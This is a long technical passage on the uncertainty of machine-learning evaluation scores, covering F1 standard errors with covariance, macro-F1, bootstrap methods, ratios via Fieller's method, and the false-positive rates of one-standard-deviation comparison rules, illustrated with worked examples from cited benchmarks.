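Model A's precision is 0.80 on 100 flagged items, so its variance is 0.8 × 0.2/100 = 0.0016. Its recall is 0.80 on 100 positive items and has the same variance. The partial derivative of F1 with respect to precision is 2 × recall²/(precision + recall)², which is 0.5 here, and the derivative with respect to recall is also 0.5. If precision and recall are treated as independent, the variance of F1 is 0.25 × 0.0016 + 0.25 × 0.0016 = 0.0008 and the standard error is 0.028. The correct standard error is 0.031, so assuming independence gives a value about 9% too small.

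Precision and recall both contain the true positives. If a new set of items happens to suit the model, it finds more of the positives, and both numbers tend to go up. Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, include this covariance in a formula for several classes. For a single class it is:

covariance = TP × FP × FN / ((TP + FP)² × (TP + FN)²)

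For Model A, the covariance between precision and recall is 80 × 20 × 20/(100² × 100²) = 0.00032. The missing term is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.00032 = 0.00016, and adding it to 0.0008 gives the correct variance of 0.00096.

Dividing the covariance by the two standard errors gives a correlation of √((1 − precision)(1 − recall)), or 0.2 for Model A. The correlation is never negative, so the shortcut never overstates the uncertainty. The error is largest for weak models:

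| Precision and recall | Correlation between them | Shortcut too small by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 2% |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 9% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 18% |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 25% |

*Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* uses the delta method of Takahashi and colleagues to calculate the uncertainty of F1, because precision and recall are correlated. It runs the method from an existing Python library.

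The same problem affects any score built from correlated parts. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) combines several measurements of an AI system into one compliance score and compares the width of its interval with and without the covariances. For Model A's F1, the ratio of the two widths would be 0.0310/0.0283, or about 1.10. There is no ready formula for the covariances in the compliance scores, so the paper estimates them by resampling the data and then applies the delta method.

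### Which F1 a paper reports

Papers use the name F1 for several scores, and each needs its own standard error.

| Score | How to calculate it | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| F1 from pooled counts | add up TP, FP and FN over all items, then apply the F1 formula | √(F1(1−F1)(2−F1)/(2TP+FP+FN)) |
| Macro-F1 | calculate F1 for each class, then average over classes | error propagation with covariances between classes, or resampling |
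| Average per-question F1 | give each answer its own F1, then average over questions | standard deviation of the question scores, divided by √n |

Macro-F1 is common when a model sorts items into more than two classes. Takahashi and colleagues work through an example with 100 items in three classes:

| | Items in the class | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 7 | 0.308 |
| Class 2 | 74 | 0.927 |
| Class 3 | 19 | 0.833 |
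| Macro-F1 | 100 | 0.689 |

The macro-F1 has a standard error of 0.065, and its 95% interval runs from 0.562 to 0.817. Class 1 accounts for nearly three quarters of the variance because it has only seven items but a third of the weight. Its F1 has a standard error of 0.167 by the pooled formula.

The F1 scores of the classes are also correlated. When the model puts a Class 1 item into Class 2, it creates a false negative for Class 1 and a false positive for Class 2, so one mistake lowers both scores. Treating the three scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.060 instead of 0.065.

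The same classifier has a micro-F1 of 0.87. Micro-F1 is a single F1 calculated from the counts summed over all classes. If every item has exactly one true label and one predicted label, each mistake counts once as a false positive and once as a false negative, so micro-F1 equals the accuracy. The accuracy formula then gives a standard error of √(0.87 × 0.13/100) = 0.034, about half that of the macro-F1.

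A second version of macro-F1 averages precision and recall over the classes first and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. In the three-class example it is 0.691, almost the same as the usual version. But in one scenario that Takahashi and colleagues simulate, the two versions are 0.44 and 0.55, so readers need to know which one a paper used before they compare its score with another paper's.

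Takahashi and colleagues also apply their formulas to published results on sleep stages. A neural network classified about 59,000 half-minute recordings of sleepers into five stages and reached a macro-F1 of 0.805, with a 95% interval from 0.801 to 0.809. The best of three competing methods reached 0.772. The interval is probably too narrow, because the recordings come from only 62 people and the calculation treats each recording as independent.

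Hong and colleagues address this by keeping the derivatives and replacing the multinomial covariances with ones calculated from each person's totals. They simulated datasets of 50 groups, each containing 100 to 300 strongly correlated items. The macro-F1 had a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points across the simulated datasets. Their group-based standard error was also 1.4 points, but the ordinary one was 0.4. The simulation does not show how strong the correlation is in the sleep data, so the true interval there could be anywhere from slightly wider to several times wider.

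### F1 scores for individual answers

Reading-comprehension benchmarks often give each answer an F1 score based on the words it shares with the reference answer. If the reference is "red brick house" and the model answers "brick house", precision is 1, recall is 2/3, and F1 is 0.8. The benchmark score is the mean of these values, so its uncertainty is the usual standard error of the mean.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 language models, gives 95% intervals of ±1.96 × √(S(1−S)/N), where S is the score and N is the number of questions. The report omits intervals for scores that are not simple averages, so it does not apply the formula to F1 scores based on pooled counts. But Miller points out that Meta also used the formula for averages of fractional scores such as per-question F1, where it is incorrect because it assumes that every answer earns either 0 or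 1.

For fractional scores, the yes/no formula tends to make the interval too wide. Suppose a model scores 1.0 on 50 questions and 0.6 on another 50. The average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the standard error is 0.02. The yes/no formula gives √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, twice as much, because scores of only 0 and 1 that average 0.8 are much more spread out than these.

Miller also thinks Meta's intervals for reading comprehension are probably too narrow, because they ignore the fact that some questions share a passage. The two errors have opposite effects on the width of the interval, but on DROP the effect of shared passages is larger. With 9,622 questions, the yes/no formula cannot give a standard error above 0.51 points on a 100-point scale, whereas Miller's figure for an Anthropic model, which accounts for shared passages, was 1.34 points.

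### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without derivatives or covariances. It treats the test set as a stand-in for the population and draws new test sets from it. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, describes the procedure, which for Model A would go as follows:

1. Draw 200 items at random from the 200 test items, putting each one back before the next draw. Some items appear several times and others not at all.
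2. Calculate F1 on the new set. If it has 76 true positives, 23 false positives and 18 false negatives, F1 is 152/193 = 0.788.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and sort the 1,000 scores.

The standard deviation of these scores estimates the standard error, and for Model A it would be close to 0.031. The 25th and 975th scores in the sorted list form a 95% percentile interval. This interval does not have to be symmetric, which suits a score that cannot exceed 1. Because the resampling is random, the standard error estimated from 1,000 repetitions typically varies by about 2% from one run of the bootstrap to the next.

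Error propagation gives an approximate formula for the standard error of an F1 score, but researchers sometimes justify the bootstrap by saying that nothing else is available. *Decoupling Parcellation from Classification* (2026), which compares brain-scan methods for detecting Alzheimer's disease, gives as one reason for bootstrapping that F1 "has no closed-form variance", and Anglin writes that F1 has no readily available formula for its standard error. The brain-scan paper's other reasons are better, including that F1 is non-linear and that the approximation may be poor on small samples. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages over many questions.

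The bootstrap can also fail with small samples. If a model makes no mistakes, every resample has an F1 of 1 and the interval has zero width, as it does with the accuracy and propagation formulas. Anglin suggests adding one or two imaginary items to each of the four groups before resampling. A perfect model then has at least one false positive and one false negative, so its interval has some width. Adding one item to each of Model A's groups gives an F1 of 162/204 = 0.794, which moves its interval down slightly.

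The brain-scan paper uses another refinement, the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval, which takes its endpoints from different positions in the sorted list to adjust for bias and skewness in the resampled scores.

The brain-scan paper also resamples positives and negatives separately, so that every new test set has as many of each as the original. For Model A, this would give a standard error of about 0.029 instead of 0.031, because F1 depends partly on how common positives are. The smaller value is right if the makers of the test chose 100 positives and 100 negatives, and the larger is right if they took 200 items without regard to class and 100 happened to be positive.

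When items come in related groups, the bootstrap has to draw whole groups. *RDMA* (2025), a system that finds mentions of rare diseases in health records, draws whole documents, adds up their true positives, false positives and false negatives, and calculates one F1 score from the totals.

Fracarolli and Riezler (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard to Beat*, do the same with patients. They predicted the next day's answers to a questionnaire that doctors fill in about patients in intensive care, and scored 281,952 answers from 539 patients. For the bootstrap, they resampled patients and kept all of each patient's answers together for both methods being compared. The best learned model had a macro-F1 0.0019 higher than a simple rule that mostly copied the previous day's answers, with a 95% interval from 0.0006 to 0.0031. The interval excludes zero, but the same model's accuracy was 0.0022 lower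 than the rule's.

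## Carrying uncertainty into averages, ratios and relative gains

Papers often report figures that combine several scores, such as an average over tasks, a percentage improvement, or the ratio of one change's effect to another's. The propagation formula that gave the standard error of F1 also applies to these figures. It is exact for averages and accurate enough for most percentage gains, but it can be very inaccurate for a ratio of two small effects. Below, the number after ± is one standard error unless stated otherwise.

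### Averages over tasks

An average of k scores changes by 1/k of any change in one of them. If the errors in the scores are independent, the propagation formula gives:

standard error of an average = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₖ²) / k

Suppose Model A has an F1 of 0.80 ± 0.031 on one test and scores 0.70 ± 0.040 and 0.60 ± 0.050 on two others, where each ± value is the standard error of that score. Its average is 0.70, with a standard error of √(0.031² + 0.040² + 0.050²)/3 = 0.024. This is smaller than any of the three individual errors because independent errors partly cancel.

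Positively correlated errors do not fully cancel in an average, so the error formula must then include the covariance terms. *From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) reports tests of four language models on XQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark with the same 1,190 questions in 12 languages. For Google's gemma2-9B, the standard error of the F1 score in a single language averages 1.21 points on a 100-point scale. If the errors in the 12 languages were independent, the average over languages would have a standard error of 1.21/√12 = 0.35. But the questions are translations of each other, so a set that is unusually hard in one language is probably hard in all of them. Question noise contributes 0.95 points in a typical language and answer noise 0.74. If the question noise were identical in all 12 languages, averaging would reduce only the answer noise, and the standard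 error of the average would be nearly 1.0.

### Error within tasks and variation between tasks

The standard error of 0.35 also treats the 12 languages as fixed. A benchmark with 12 other languages would have produced a different average, since gemma2-9B's scores vary across languages with a standard deviation of 5.05. If the 12 languages represent a larger population of languages, the standard error of the average is about 5.05/√12 = 1.5, four times as large.

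Model A's three tests show the same effect. Their scores of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 have a standard deviation of 0.10. If the tests are treated as a sample of possible tasks, the average is 0.70 ± 0.058 instead of 0.70 ± 0.024. The larger uncertainty already includes the measurement error within each task, because that error adds to the spread of the observed scores.

For a comparison between models, what matters is how much the gap varies between tasks. Sälevä and colleagues print the gap between two of their models, Clarus-7B and TowerInstruct-7B, for every XQuAD language. Over the 12 languages it averages 6.3 points, but it ranges up to 21 points in Thai and reverses in Chinese, German and Russian. The two kinds of error lead to very different intervals:

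| | Standard error of the 6.3-point gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| These 12 languages only, errors independent | 0.4 | 5.5 to 7.1 |
| The 12 languages as a sample of languages | 2.7 | 0.3 to 12.3 |

(The second interval uses a factor of 2.20, the one for 12 values.)

A company that serves customers only in these 12 languages, in equal numbers, can use the first row. Anyone claiming that one model is better at multilingual question answering in general needs the second row, which is still a rough guide because the languages are not a random sample.

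Sälevä and colleagues found a similar pattern in named entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and organisations in text. They used 61 datasets in 51 languages. With the datasets fixed, the standard errors of the models' averages were mostly between 0.1 and 0.5 F1 points. When the researchers also resampled the datasets, every standard error was at least 0.5, and many were much larger.

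The researchers also found that two models, Glot500 and XLM-R, differed by 0.79 points on average across 61 datasets, which was 2.43 standard errors. When they drew only 10 of the datasets at a time, the gap fell to 1.15 standard errors. This fall does not establish that the gap varies between datasets, because an average over fewer datasets is less precise even if all datasets are alike. Going from 61 datasets to 10 would by itself multiply the standard error by √(61/10), or about 2.5, and reduce 2.43 to about 1.0.

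Within a single benchmark, the corresponding split is between noise from the choice of questions and noise from variation in a model's answers to the same question. *L2-Bench* (2026), which tests models on language teaching, scores each of its 1,000 tasks over three runs. Differences between tasks account for 85–92% of the variance used to calculate the standard error of its overall score.

Some published error bars leave out this larger part, the variation between tasks. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard bases its error bars on the spread of repeated trials within each task, which treats the tasks as fixed. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 programming tasks with five runs each, uses the variation between tasks for its main intervals and reports the noise between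 runs separately. Reporting both seems the best practice because readers can choose the figure that matches their question.

Neither figure accounts for mistakes in the answer key, but error propagation can handle those too. In *New metric formulas that include measurement errors in machine learning*, Michelucci and Venturini (2023) calculate that if each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, a measured accuracy of 0.85 becomes an expected 0.815.

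### An average over puzzle sizes

Bruun and Smart (2025) use one-sigma errors and Gaussian propagation throughout *MultiZebraLogic*. Their benchmark consists of zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house and what job, pet or hobby each person has. They compared two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o mini, on 100 puzzles of each size. On puzzles with four houses and five attributes per person (4×5), o3-mini solved 42 of 100, which they report as 0.42 ± 0.05. The accuracy formula gives the same error, √(0.42 × 0.58/100) ≈ 0.05.

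To get one overall comparison, Bruun and Smart subtracted the two accuracies for each puzzle size and averaged the differences, which gave o3-mini a lead of 0.47 ± 0.04. They calculated the ±0.04 from how much the lead varies between sizes, rather than propagating it from the errors within each size.

The paper's printed formula gives the standard deviation of the leads and omits the division by √N that would turn it into a standard error. The published numbers suggest that only the formula is wrong and that the division was done in the calculations. In another average, five irrelevant clues lower o3-mini's accuracy by 0.032 ± 0.007, although the drop on 4×5 puzzles is 0.15. The paper lists 18 puzzle sizes. With one value of 0.15 and a mean of 0.032, the standard deviation across 18 sizes must be at least 0.029, which is four times the printed uncertainty. Dividing 0.029 by √18 gives 0.007,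 which matches the printed uncertainty.

Propagating the errors within each puzzle size would have given a smaller uncertainty for the lead. Each accuracy has a standard error of at most 0.05, so the standard error of each difference is at most √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.07. If both models attempted all 18 sizes, the average difference has a standard error of at most 0.07/√18 = 0.017. The published 0.04 is more than twice this because the true lead varies with puzzle size. It is largest on medium puzzles, which are hard for GPT-4o mini but still easy for o3-mini.

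The right figure again depends on the claim. Another team that generated new puzzles of the same sizes should expect the average lead to move by about 0.017 or less. The ±0.04 would apply if the sizes were redrawn at random, but Bruun and Smart chose a regular grid from small to large, so it is unclear what population they represent. The conclusion holds with either error, because 0.47 is more than 11 times the larger one.

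Bruun and Smart also treat the two models' scores as independent, though they acknowledge that both models can be tested on the same puzzles. Shared puzzles usually make the true error of the lead at each size smaller than the error calculated by assuming independence. The assumption does not affect the ±0.04, which depends only on the observed leads.

### Percentage gains

Model B's F1 of 0.84 is 5% higher than Model A's 0.80. A percentage gain is a ratio minus one, and subtracting one does not change the uncertainty, so the formula for a ratio y/x covers both:

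standard error of y/x ≈ (y/x) × √((σx/x)² + (σy/y)² − 2 × covariance/(xy))

If we treat the scores of Models A and B as independent, the standard error of their ratio is 1.05 × √((0.031/0.80)² + (0.028/0.84)²) = 0.054. The relative gain is 5.0% ± 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −5.5% to 15.5%.

Some researchers ignore the error in Model A's score and simply divide Model B's standard error by that score, which here would give 3.5 points instead of 5.4. Franz (2007) calls this the zero-variance method and advises against it in *Ratios*, a guide for experimental psychologists.

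A developer could also report that Model B makes 20% fewer errors, since 1 − F1 falls from 0.20 to 0.16. That sounds much better than a 5% gain, but the same formula gives the reduction a standard error of 19 percentage points, so the evidence for it is about as weak.

Percentages and percentage points are easy to confuse when an error is attached. Bruun and Smart write that five irrelevant clues reduce o3-mini's accuracy on 4×5 puzzles by "15±7 %". Accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.42, so the 15 is in percentage points. As a share of the original accuracy, the drop is (26 ± 11)%, if the two scores are independent.

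Averaging percentage gains over tasks is riskier than averaging scores. Suppose a new model raises one score from 0.02 to 0.04 and another from 0.80 to 0.84. The gains of 100% and 5% average 52.5%, but the average score rises by only 7.3%, from 0.41 to 0.44. Nearly all of the 52.5% comes from a task on which both models almost always fail, and a few lucky answers on that task could double or halve the figure. Franz's simulations show that averages of individual ratios can be biased and highly variable, and that the coverage of their confidence intervals can get worse with a larger sample.

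The propagation formula usually works well for a single percentage gain. *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* (Deng, Knoblich and Lu, 2018) describes its use in Microsoft's online experiments and tests it on 10,000 simulated datasets per setting. Its 95% intervals had coverage of 94.9% to 95.1% with 200 or more observations per group, and 93.2% to 94.2% with only 20. In all these simulations, the denominator was at least four times its standard error. Model A's score is 26 times its standard error, so the approximation is safe there too.

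### A ratio of two effects

The denominator is much less certain when it is a small difference between scores. Bruun and Smart found that one irrelevant clue lowers o3-mini's average accuracy by 0.009 ± 0.003, and five clues lower it by 0.032 ± 0.007. They conclude that five clues lower accuracy "4±1 times" as much as one.

The ratio formula gives the same result. The ratio is 0.032/0.009 = 3.6, and its standard error is 3.6 × √((0.007/0.032)² + (0.003/0.009)²) = 1.4. Rounding 3.6 ± 1.4 to whole numbers gives 4 ± 1. This rounding noticeably narrows the 95% interval, since doubling the printed error gives a range from 2 to 6, while the unrounded figures give 0.8 to 6.3.

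Even the unrounded interval is misleading, because division magnifies errors in a small denominator unevenly. If the true effect of one clue is one standard error lower, at 0.006, the ratio rises from 3.6 to 5.3, but if it is one standard error higher, at 0.012, the ratio falls only to 2.7. At two standard errors lower, the ratio is 10.7, and at three the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined. The straight-line approximation does not capture this asymmetry, so its interval extends equally far in both directions.

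Fieller's method, which dates from 1940, avoids the division. If the true ratio is r, then the effect of five clues minus r times the effect of one clue should be zero, apart from chance. This difference is a simple combination of two measurements, so its standard error is √(σy² + r²σx²) if the measurements are independent. The analyst tests each candidate r and keeps those for which the difference is within 1.96 standard errors of zero.

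| Candidate ratio r | 0.032 − r × 0.009 | Standard error | z-score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.0076 | 3.0 | no |
| 5 | −0.013 | 0.0166 | −0.8 | yes |
| 8 | −0.040 | 0.0250 | −1.6 | yes |
| 12 | −0.076 | 0.0367 | −2.1 | no |

The limits are the solutions of a quadratic equation, here about 1.7 and 10.7, so there is no need to test every value. The symmetric interval of 0.8 to 6.3 is wrong at both ends because it includes a ratio of 1, which is incompatible with the data, and excludes a ratio of 8, which is compatible. A ratio of 5 is also compatible with the data, so Bruun and Smart's result does not show whether each further irrelevant clue does as much harm as the first.

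Franz considers the symmetric formula acceptable for 95% intervals if the denominator's standard error is less than a third of its value. The standard error of the effect of one clue is exactly a third of its value, so it doesn't meet this condition. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch, 2019) provides an index that helps analysts judge whether a delta-method interval is reliable at their sample size.

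If the denominator were slightly noisier, with the effect of one clue at 0.009 ± 0.005, it would not differ significantly from zero. Fieller's method would then keep every ratio above 1.4, along with some large negative ones. This is reasonable, since dividing by something that may be zero can give any large number. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) cites proofs that any method that always gives finite limits can fall short of its stated coverage by an arbitrarily large amount. Error propagation and the ordinary bootstrap are both such methods. Franz recommends a modified bootstrap that resamples Fieller's test statistic instead of the ratio.

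The interval from 1.7 to 10.7 wrongly assumes that the two effects are independent. Bruun and Smart measured both against the same baseline, o3-mini's accuracy without irrelevant clues. If the model did unusually well in that condition by chance, both effects would look too large, and the errors would partly cancel in the ratio. The propagation formula in their paper has no covariance term, and the published figures are not enough to calculate the covariance. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, Fieller's interval would narrow to between 2.1 and 8.6.

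## What a one-standard-deviation threshold implies

Model B's F1 is 0.040 higher than Model A's, and the two scores have standard errors of 0.028 and 0.031. Some researchers consider a model better if its lead exceeds one standard deviation. B meets this threshold if "one standard deviation" means the standard error of either score, but not if it means the standard error of the difference between the scores.

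### The error of a difference

The lead is B's score minus A's score. It rises by 0.01 when B's score rises by 0.01 and falls by 0.01 when A's score rises by 0.01, so the partial derivatives are 1 and −1. Error propagation squares them, which removes the minus sign. If the two errors are independent, the covariance is zero and the formula reduces to:

**standard error of a difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)**

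The errors accumulate even though the calculation subtracts one score from the other, because B may have been lucky with its questions while A was unlucky with its own. The formula has the same form as Pythagoras' theorem, with the two standard errors as the short sides of a right-angled triangle and the standard error of the difference as the long side. The standard error of the difference is therefore larger than either error but smaller than their sum. When the two errors are equal, it is 1.41 times each.

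For Models A and B, the standard error of the difference is √(0.031² + 0.028²) = 0.042. The z-score is 0.040/0.042 = 0.96 and the p-value is about 0.34, so two equally good models would show a gap at least this large in about one test out of three. The 95% confidence interval for B's lead runs from −0.042 to 0.122.

The formula usually overstates the error when both models answer the same questions, as A and B did. Miller points out that it is still useful because an analyst can apply it to scores and standard errors from two separate reports, even if the reports used different random subsets of the questions.

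Miller's guide includes two more fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, with scores on three real benchmarks. The independent formula gives:

| Benchmark | Leader | Lead in points | Standard error of the lead | z-score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (5,000 problems) | Galleon | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| HumanEval (164 problems) | Dreadnought | 3.1 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.48 |
| MGSM (250 problems, each in several languages) | Dreadnought | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.22 |

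The largest lead, Dreadnought's 3.1 points on HumanEval, is the weakest evidence because the benchmark has so few problems. The lead exceeds Dreadnought's standard error of 3.0 but not Galleon's of 3.2, so the result of a one-standard-error rule depends on which model's error the analyst uses.

### Three versions of the rule

For two scores with equal, independent standard errors, the table shows how large a lead each version of the rule requires and how often chance alone would produce a lead that large between two equally good models. The last two rows are for comparison.

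| Rule for calling one model better | Lead required, in standard errors of one score | z-score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead exceeds one model's standard error | 1 | 0.71 | 48% |
| Lead exceeds the standard error of the difference | 1.41 | 1.00 | 32% |
| One-sigma error bars do not overlap | 2 | 1.41 | 16% |
| Difference is significant at the 0.05 level | 2.77 | 1.96 | 5% |
| 95% intervals do not overlap | 3.92 | 2.77 | 0.6% |

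When two models are equally good, the loosest version still declares a winner about half the time. The overlap version is stricter because it adds the two standard errors together, while the correct formula takes the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives the overlap version a false positive rate of 16%, which few people would guess from the error bars.

These rates include false winners in both directions. If a researcher only wants to know whether a new model beats an old one, and would never report the opposite result, the rates are halved, to 24%, 16% and 8% for the one-sigma versions.

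The difference between models A and B meets only the loosest version of the one-standard-deviation rule. Model A's one-sigma bar runs from 0.769 to 0.831 and model B's from 0.812 to 0.868, so the bars overlap. B's lead would have to exceed 0.059 for them not to.

The zebra puzzles of Bruun and Smart provide a real case in which the versions disagree. The researchers wanted to know whether a culture-specific theme makes a puzzle harder for o3-mini. They gave the model 100 of the larger (4×5) puzzles about smørrebrød, the Danish open sandwich, 100 about people in houses in Danish, and 100 about houses in English:

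| Theme | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Danish smørrebrød | 0.42 ± 0.05 |
| Danish houses | 0.33 ± 0.05 |
| English houses | 0.40 ± 0.05 |

The two Danish themes differ by 0.09, with a standard error of 0.068, so z is 1.3 and p is about 0.19. The difference exceeds one standard error by either definition, although the one-sigma bars overlap slightly, between 0.37 and 0.38. The gap between Danish and English houses is 0.07, with the same standard error, so it also exceeds the threshold, but only slightly.

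Under a one-standard-error rule, Bruun and Smart could have reported that o3-mini does better on the sandwich theme than on the house theme, and better in English than in Danish. They used a threshold of two standard errors and found no significant difference in either comparison. Their other measure, which gives partial credit for each correct cell of the solution, supports this caution, with scores of 0.66, 0.66 and 0.67 for the three themes.

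### Where one sigma comes from

Bruun and Smart report errors of one standard deviation and judge differences at two, as is customary in physics. Physicists use one standard deviation to state an uncertainty, as the International Committee for Weights and Measures requested in 1986. It was not meant as a threshold for claiming that two quantities differ.

In a laboratory, a difference of one sigma normally counts as agreement. If two teams measure the same constant and estimate their errors correctly, their results will differ by more than one standard error of the difference about 32% of the time. If many pairs of results never differed by that much, a physicist would suspect that the teams had overstated their errors. For a discovery, particle physicists usually require five sigma, which chance would produce about once in 3.5 million tries.

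Statistics has its own one-sigma rule, which also treats differences of up to one sigma as ties. Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone introduced this one-standard-error rule in their 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees*. A decision tree classifies an item through a series of questions, and a larger tree contains more of them. To choose a size, the analyst estimates each tree's error rate by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing. The analyst then picks the simplest tree whose error is no more than one standard error above the lowest.

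Suppose a tree with 20 end points has an error rate of 0.200, with a standard error of 0.015, and a tree with 8 end points has an error rate of 0.210. Under the rule, the analyst chooses the smaller tree because its error rate is within one standard error of the larger tree's. The larger tree's advantage is small enough to be uncertain. The smaller tree may be slightly less accurate, but it is easier to interpret and less likely to have fitted quirks of the data.

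Breiman and colleagues chose the simpler tree when the gap was less than one standard error. A rule for comparing models uses the threshold in the opposite way, to declare a winner when the gap is more than one standard error. This use needs a separate justification, because a threshold that works for breaking ties in favour of simplicity may be far too low for a claim of superiority.

### When the standard deviation comes from training runs

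Under the one-standard-deviation rule in *TabM* (2024), which presents a neural network for tabular data, model A is better than model B if A's mean score minus A's standard deviation is higher than B's mean score. The means and standard deviations come from 15 training runs of each model with different random seeds.

Rudenko, Bulgakov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression*, use the same rule to compare objectives, the formulas that a network is trained to minimise. They call a method "significantly better" if it passes. They use the rule because it sorts methods into tiers and doesn't count negligible gains as wins.

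Adding runs shrinks the standard error of a mean but not the standard deviation. If both models have the same standard deviation s across k runs, each mean has a standard error of s/√k, and the difference has a standard error of s√(2/k). A lead of exactly one standard deviation therefore gives:

t = s / (s√(2/k)) = √(k/2)

(A t-value is a z-score for cases where the analyst has estimated the standard error from a small sample. Its p-value is larger than that of the same z-score, to allow for the error in that estimate.)

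The strictness of the rule therefore depends on how many runs the researchers could afford:

| Runs per model | t for a lead of one standard deviation | p-value | False positive rate of the *TabM* version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.22 | 0.29 | 35% |
| 5 | 1.58 | 0.15 | 19% |
| 10 | 2.24 | 0.04 | 5% |
| 15 | 2.74 | 0.01 | 2% |

The p-values assume that the analyst estimates the standard deviation from both models' runs, but the *TabM* version uses only the leader's. With only a few runs, this estimate can be too low, which makes the threshold too easy for the leader to pass. The rates in the last column are therefore somewhat higher than the p-values.

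With 15 runs, the rule is stricter than the conventional 5% test. Rudenko and colleagues tested a simple network on 41 datasets and compared the usual objective, mean squared error, with quantile loss, which trains the network to predict a range of likely outcomes. Quantile loss won on 21 datasets, tied on 15 and lost on 5. If the two objectives were equally good, the rule would declare a winner by chance on fewer than one of the 41 datasets, on average. Training noise can't explain this result, but the runs on each dataset used the same test data and tuned settings, so they don't measure variation from those sources.

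The rule can fail even with 15 runs if the leading model's scores vary much less than the other model's. Suppose model A has a mean of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.005, and model B has a mean of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.03. A's lead is twice A's standard deviation, so it easily passes the threshold. But B's mean is much less certain than A's, and the difference has a standard error of √(0.005² + 0.03²)/√15 = 0.008. The t-value is 1.3, which gives a p-value of about 0.2.

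Three runs is a common number, but it leaves little room for firm conclusions. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026), which models the shapes of droplets, uses three seeds and requires a lead of twice the pooled standard deviation, a combined value for the two models. By the formula above, such a lead has a t-value of 2.4 and a p-value of about 0.07, so even this doubled threshold is slightly looser than the 0.05 convention. Applying it still changed several of the paper's conclusions, including some that had looked decisive with a single seed.

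The paper also specifies which standard deviation it uses. The sample standard deviation divides the sum of squared distances from the mean by n − 1 before taking the square root, and the population standard deviation divides it by n. With three runs, the sample standard deviation is 1.22 times the population one, so researchers who use the population formula would unknowingly lower their threshold by 18%.

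Winning all three runs is not strong evidence either. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) applies a sign test, which counts only how often each method wins. If one method wins with all three seeds, the p-value is 0.25, because three fair coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. This is the smallest p-value the test can give with three seeds, however large the lead.

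The one-standard-deviation rule is least reliable when each model is run only once. A lead of one standard deviation between two single runs has a z-score of 0.71, so the rule has a false positive rate of 48% even if the researcher knows the standard deviation exactly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) calculated a safer threshold for sparse autoencoders, tools that break down a language model's internal activity into simpler parts. Chanin ran each benchmark five times on an unchanged autoencoder to estimate the standard deviation of its score. Two later single-run scores must differ by at least 3.93 of these standard deviations to be significant at the 95% level.

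The multiplier 3.93 is √2 times 2.78. The √2 is needed because both scores contain noise, and 2.78 replaces 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. On a benchmark that measures how well an autoencoder helps remove a misleading association, the standard deviation was 0.008 at one setting, so two scores had to differ by 0.031 for the difference to be significant. Averaging over more seeds lowers this threshold.

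Readers need the number of runs to apply any of this, but papers sometimes omit it. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), which tests published leads for significance, assumes four runs when the number is missing. With four runs, a lead of one standard deviation has a p-value of 0.21. If the actual number was ten, the p-value would be 0.04, and the same lead would be significant.

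### The case for a low threshold

The main advantage of a low threshold is its statistical power. The table compares a threshold of one standard error of the difference with the conventional 95% test, and gives the real gap between the models in these standard errors too.

| Real gap | One-standard-error rule picks the better model | It picks the worse model | 95% test picks the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
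| 1 | 50% | 2% | 17% |
| 2 | 84% | 0.1% | 52% |
| 3 | 98% | almost never | 85% |

If Model B's true F1 is 0.042 above Model A's, the measured difference will exceed the one-standard-error threshold in B's favor on half of all possible 200-item test sets, and the 95% threshold on one in six. With a true gap of this size, using the lower threshold rarely leads to choosing the wrong model. Progress in machine learning often comes from many small improvements, and a laboratory that ignored every gain below the 95% threshold would discard most of them.

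A lead of one standard error is also better evidence than its p-value of 0.32 may suggest. If every possible gap, positive or negative, was equally plausible before the test, a model that leads by one standard error has about an 84% probability of really being better. For Model B, whose z-score is 0.96, the probability is 83%.

That probability assumes no prior knowledge, but researchers usually know that most changes to a model have small effects. If real gaps are typically about as large as the standard error of the difference, the same lead implies only a 76% probability that B is better. This is still well above even odds, so B is the better choice if the two models cost the same.

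But this argument doesn't support any particular threshold. When the costs are equal, the model with the higher score is the better choice, however small its lead. According to the position paper *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026), an engineer with a deadline can often reasonably pick the model with the highest average, but an average score alone doesn't justify a published claim of superiority. A one-sigma rule is stricter than the engineer needs and still too loose to support a published claim.

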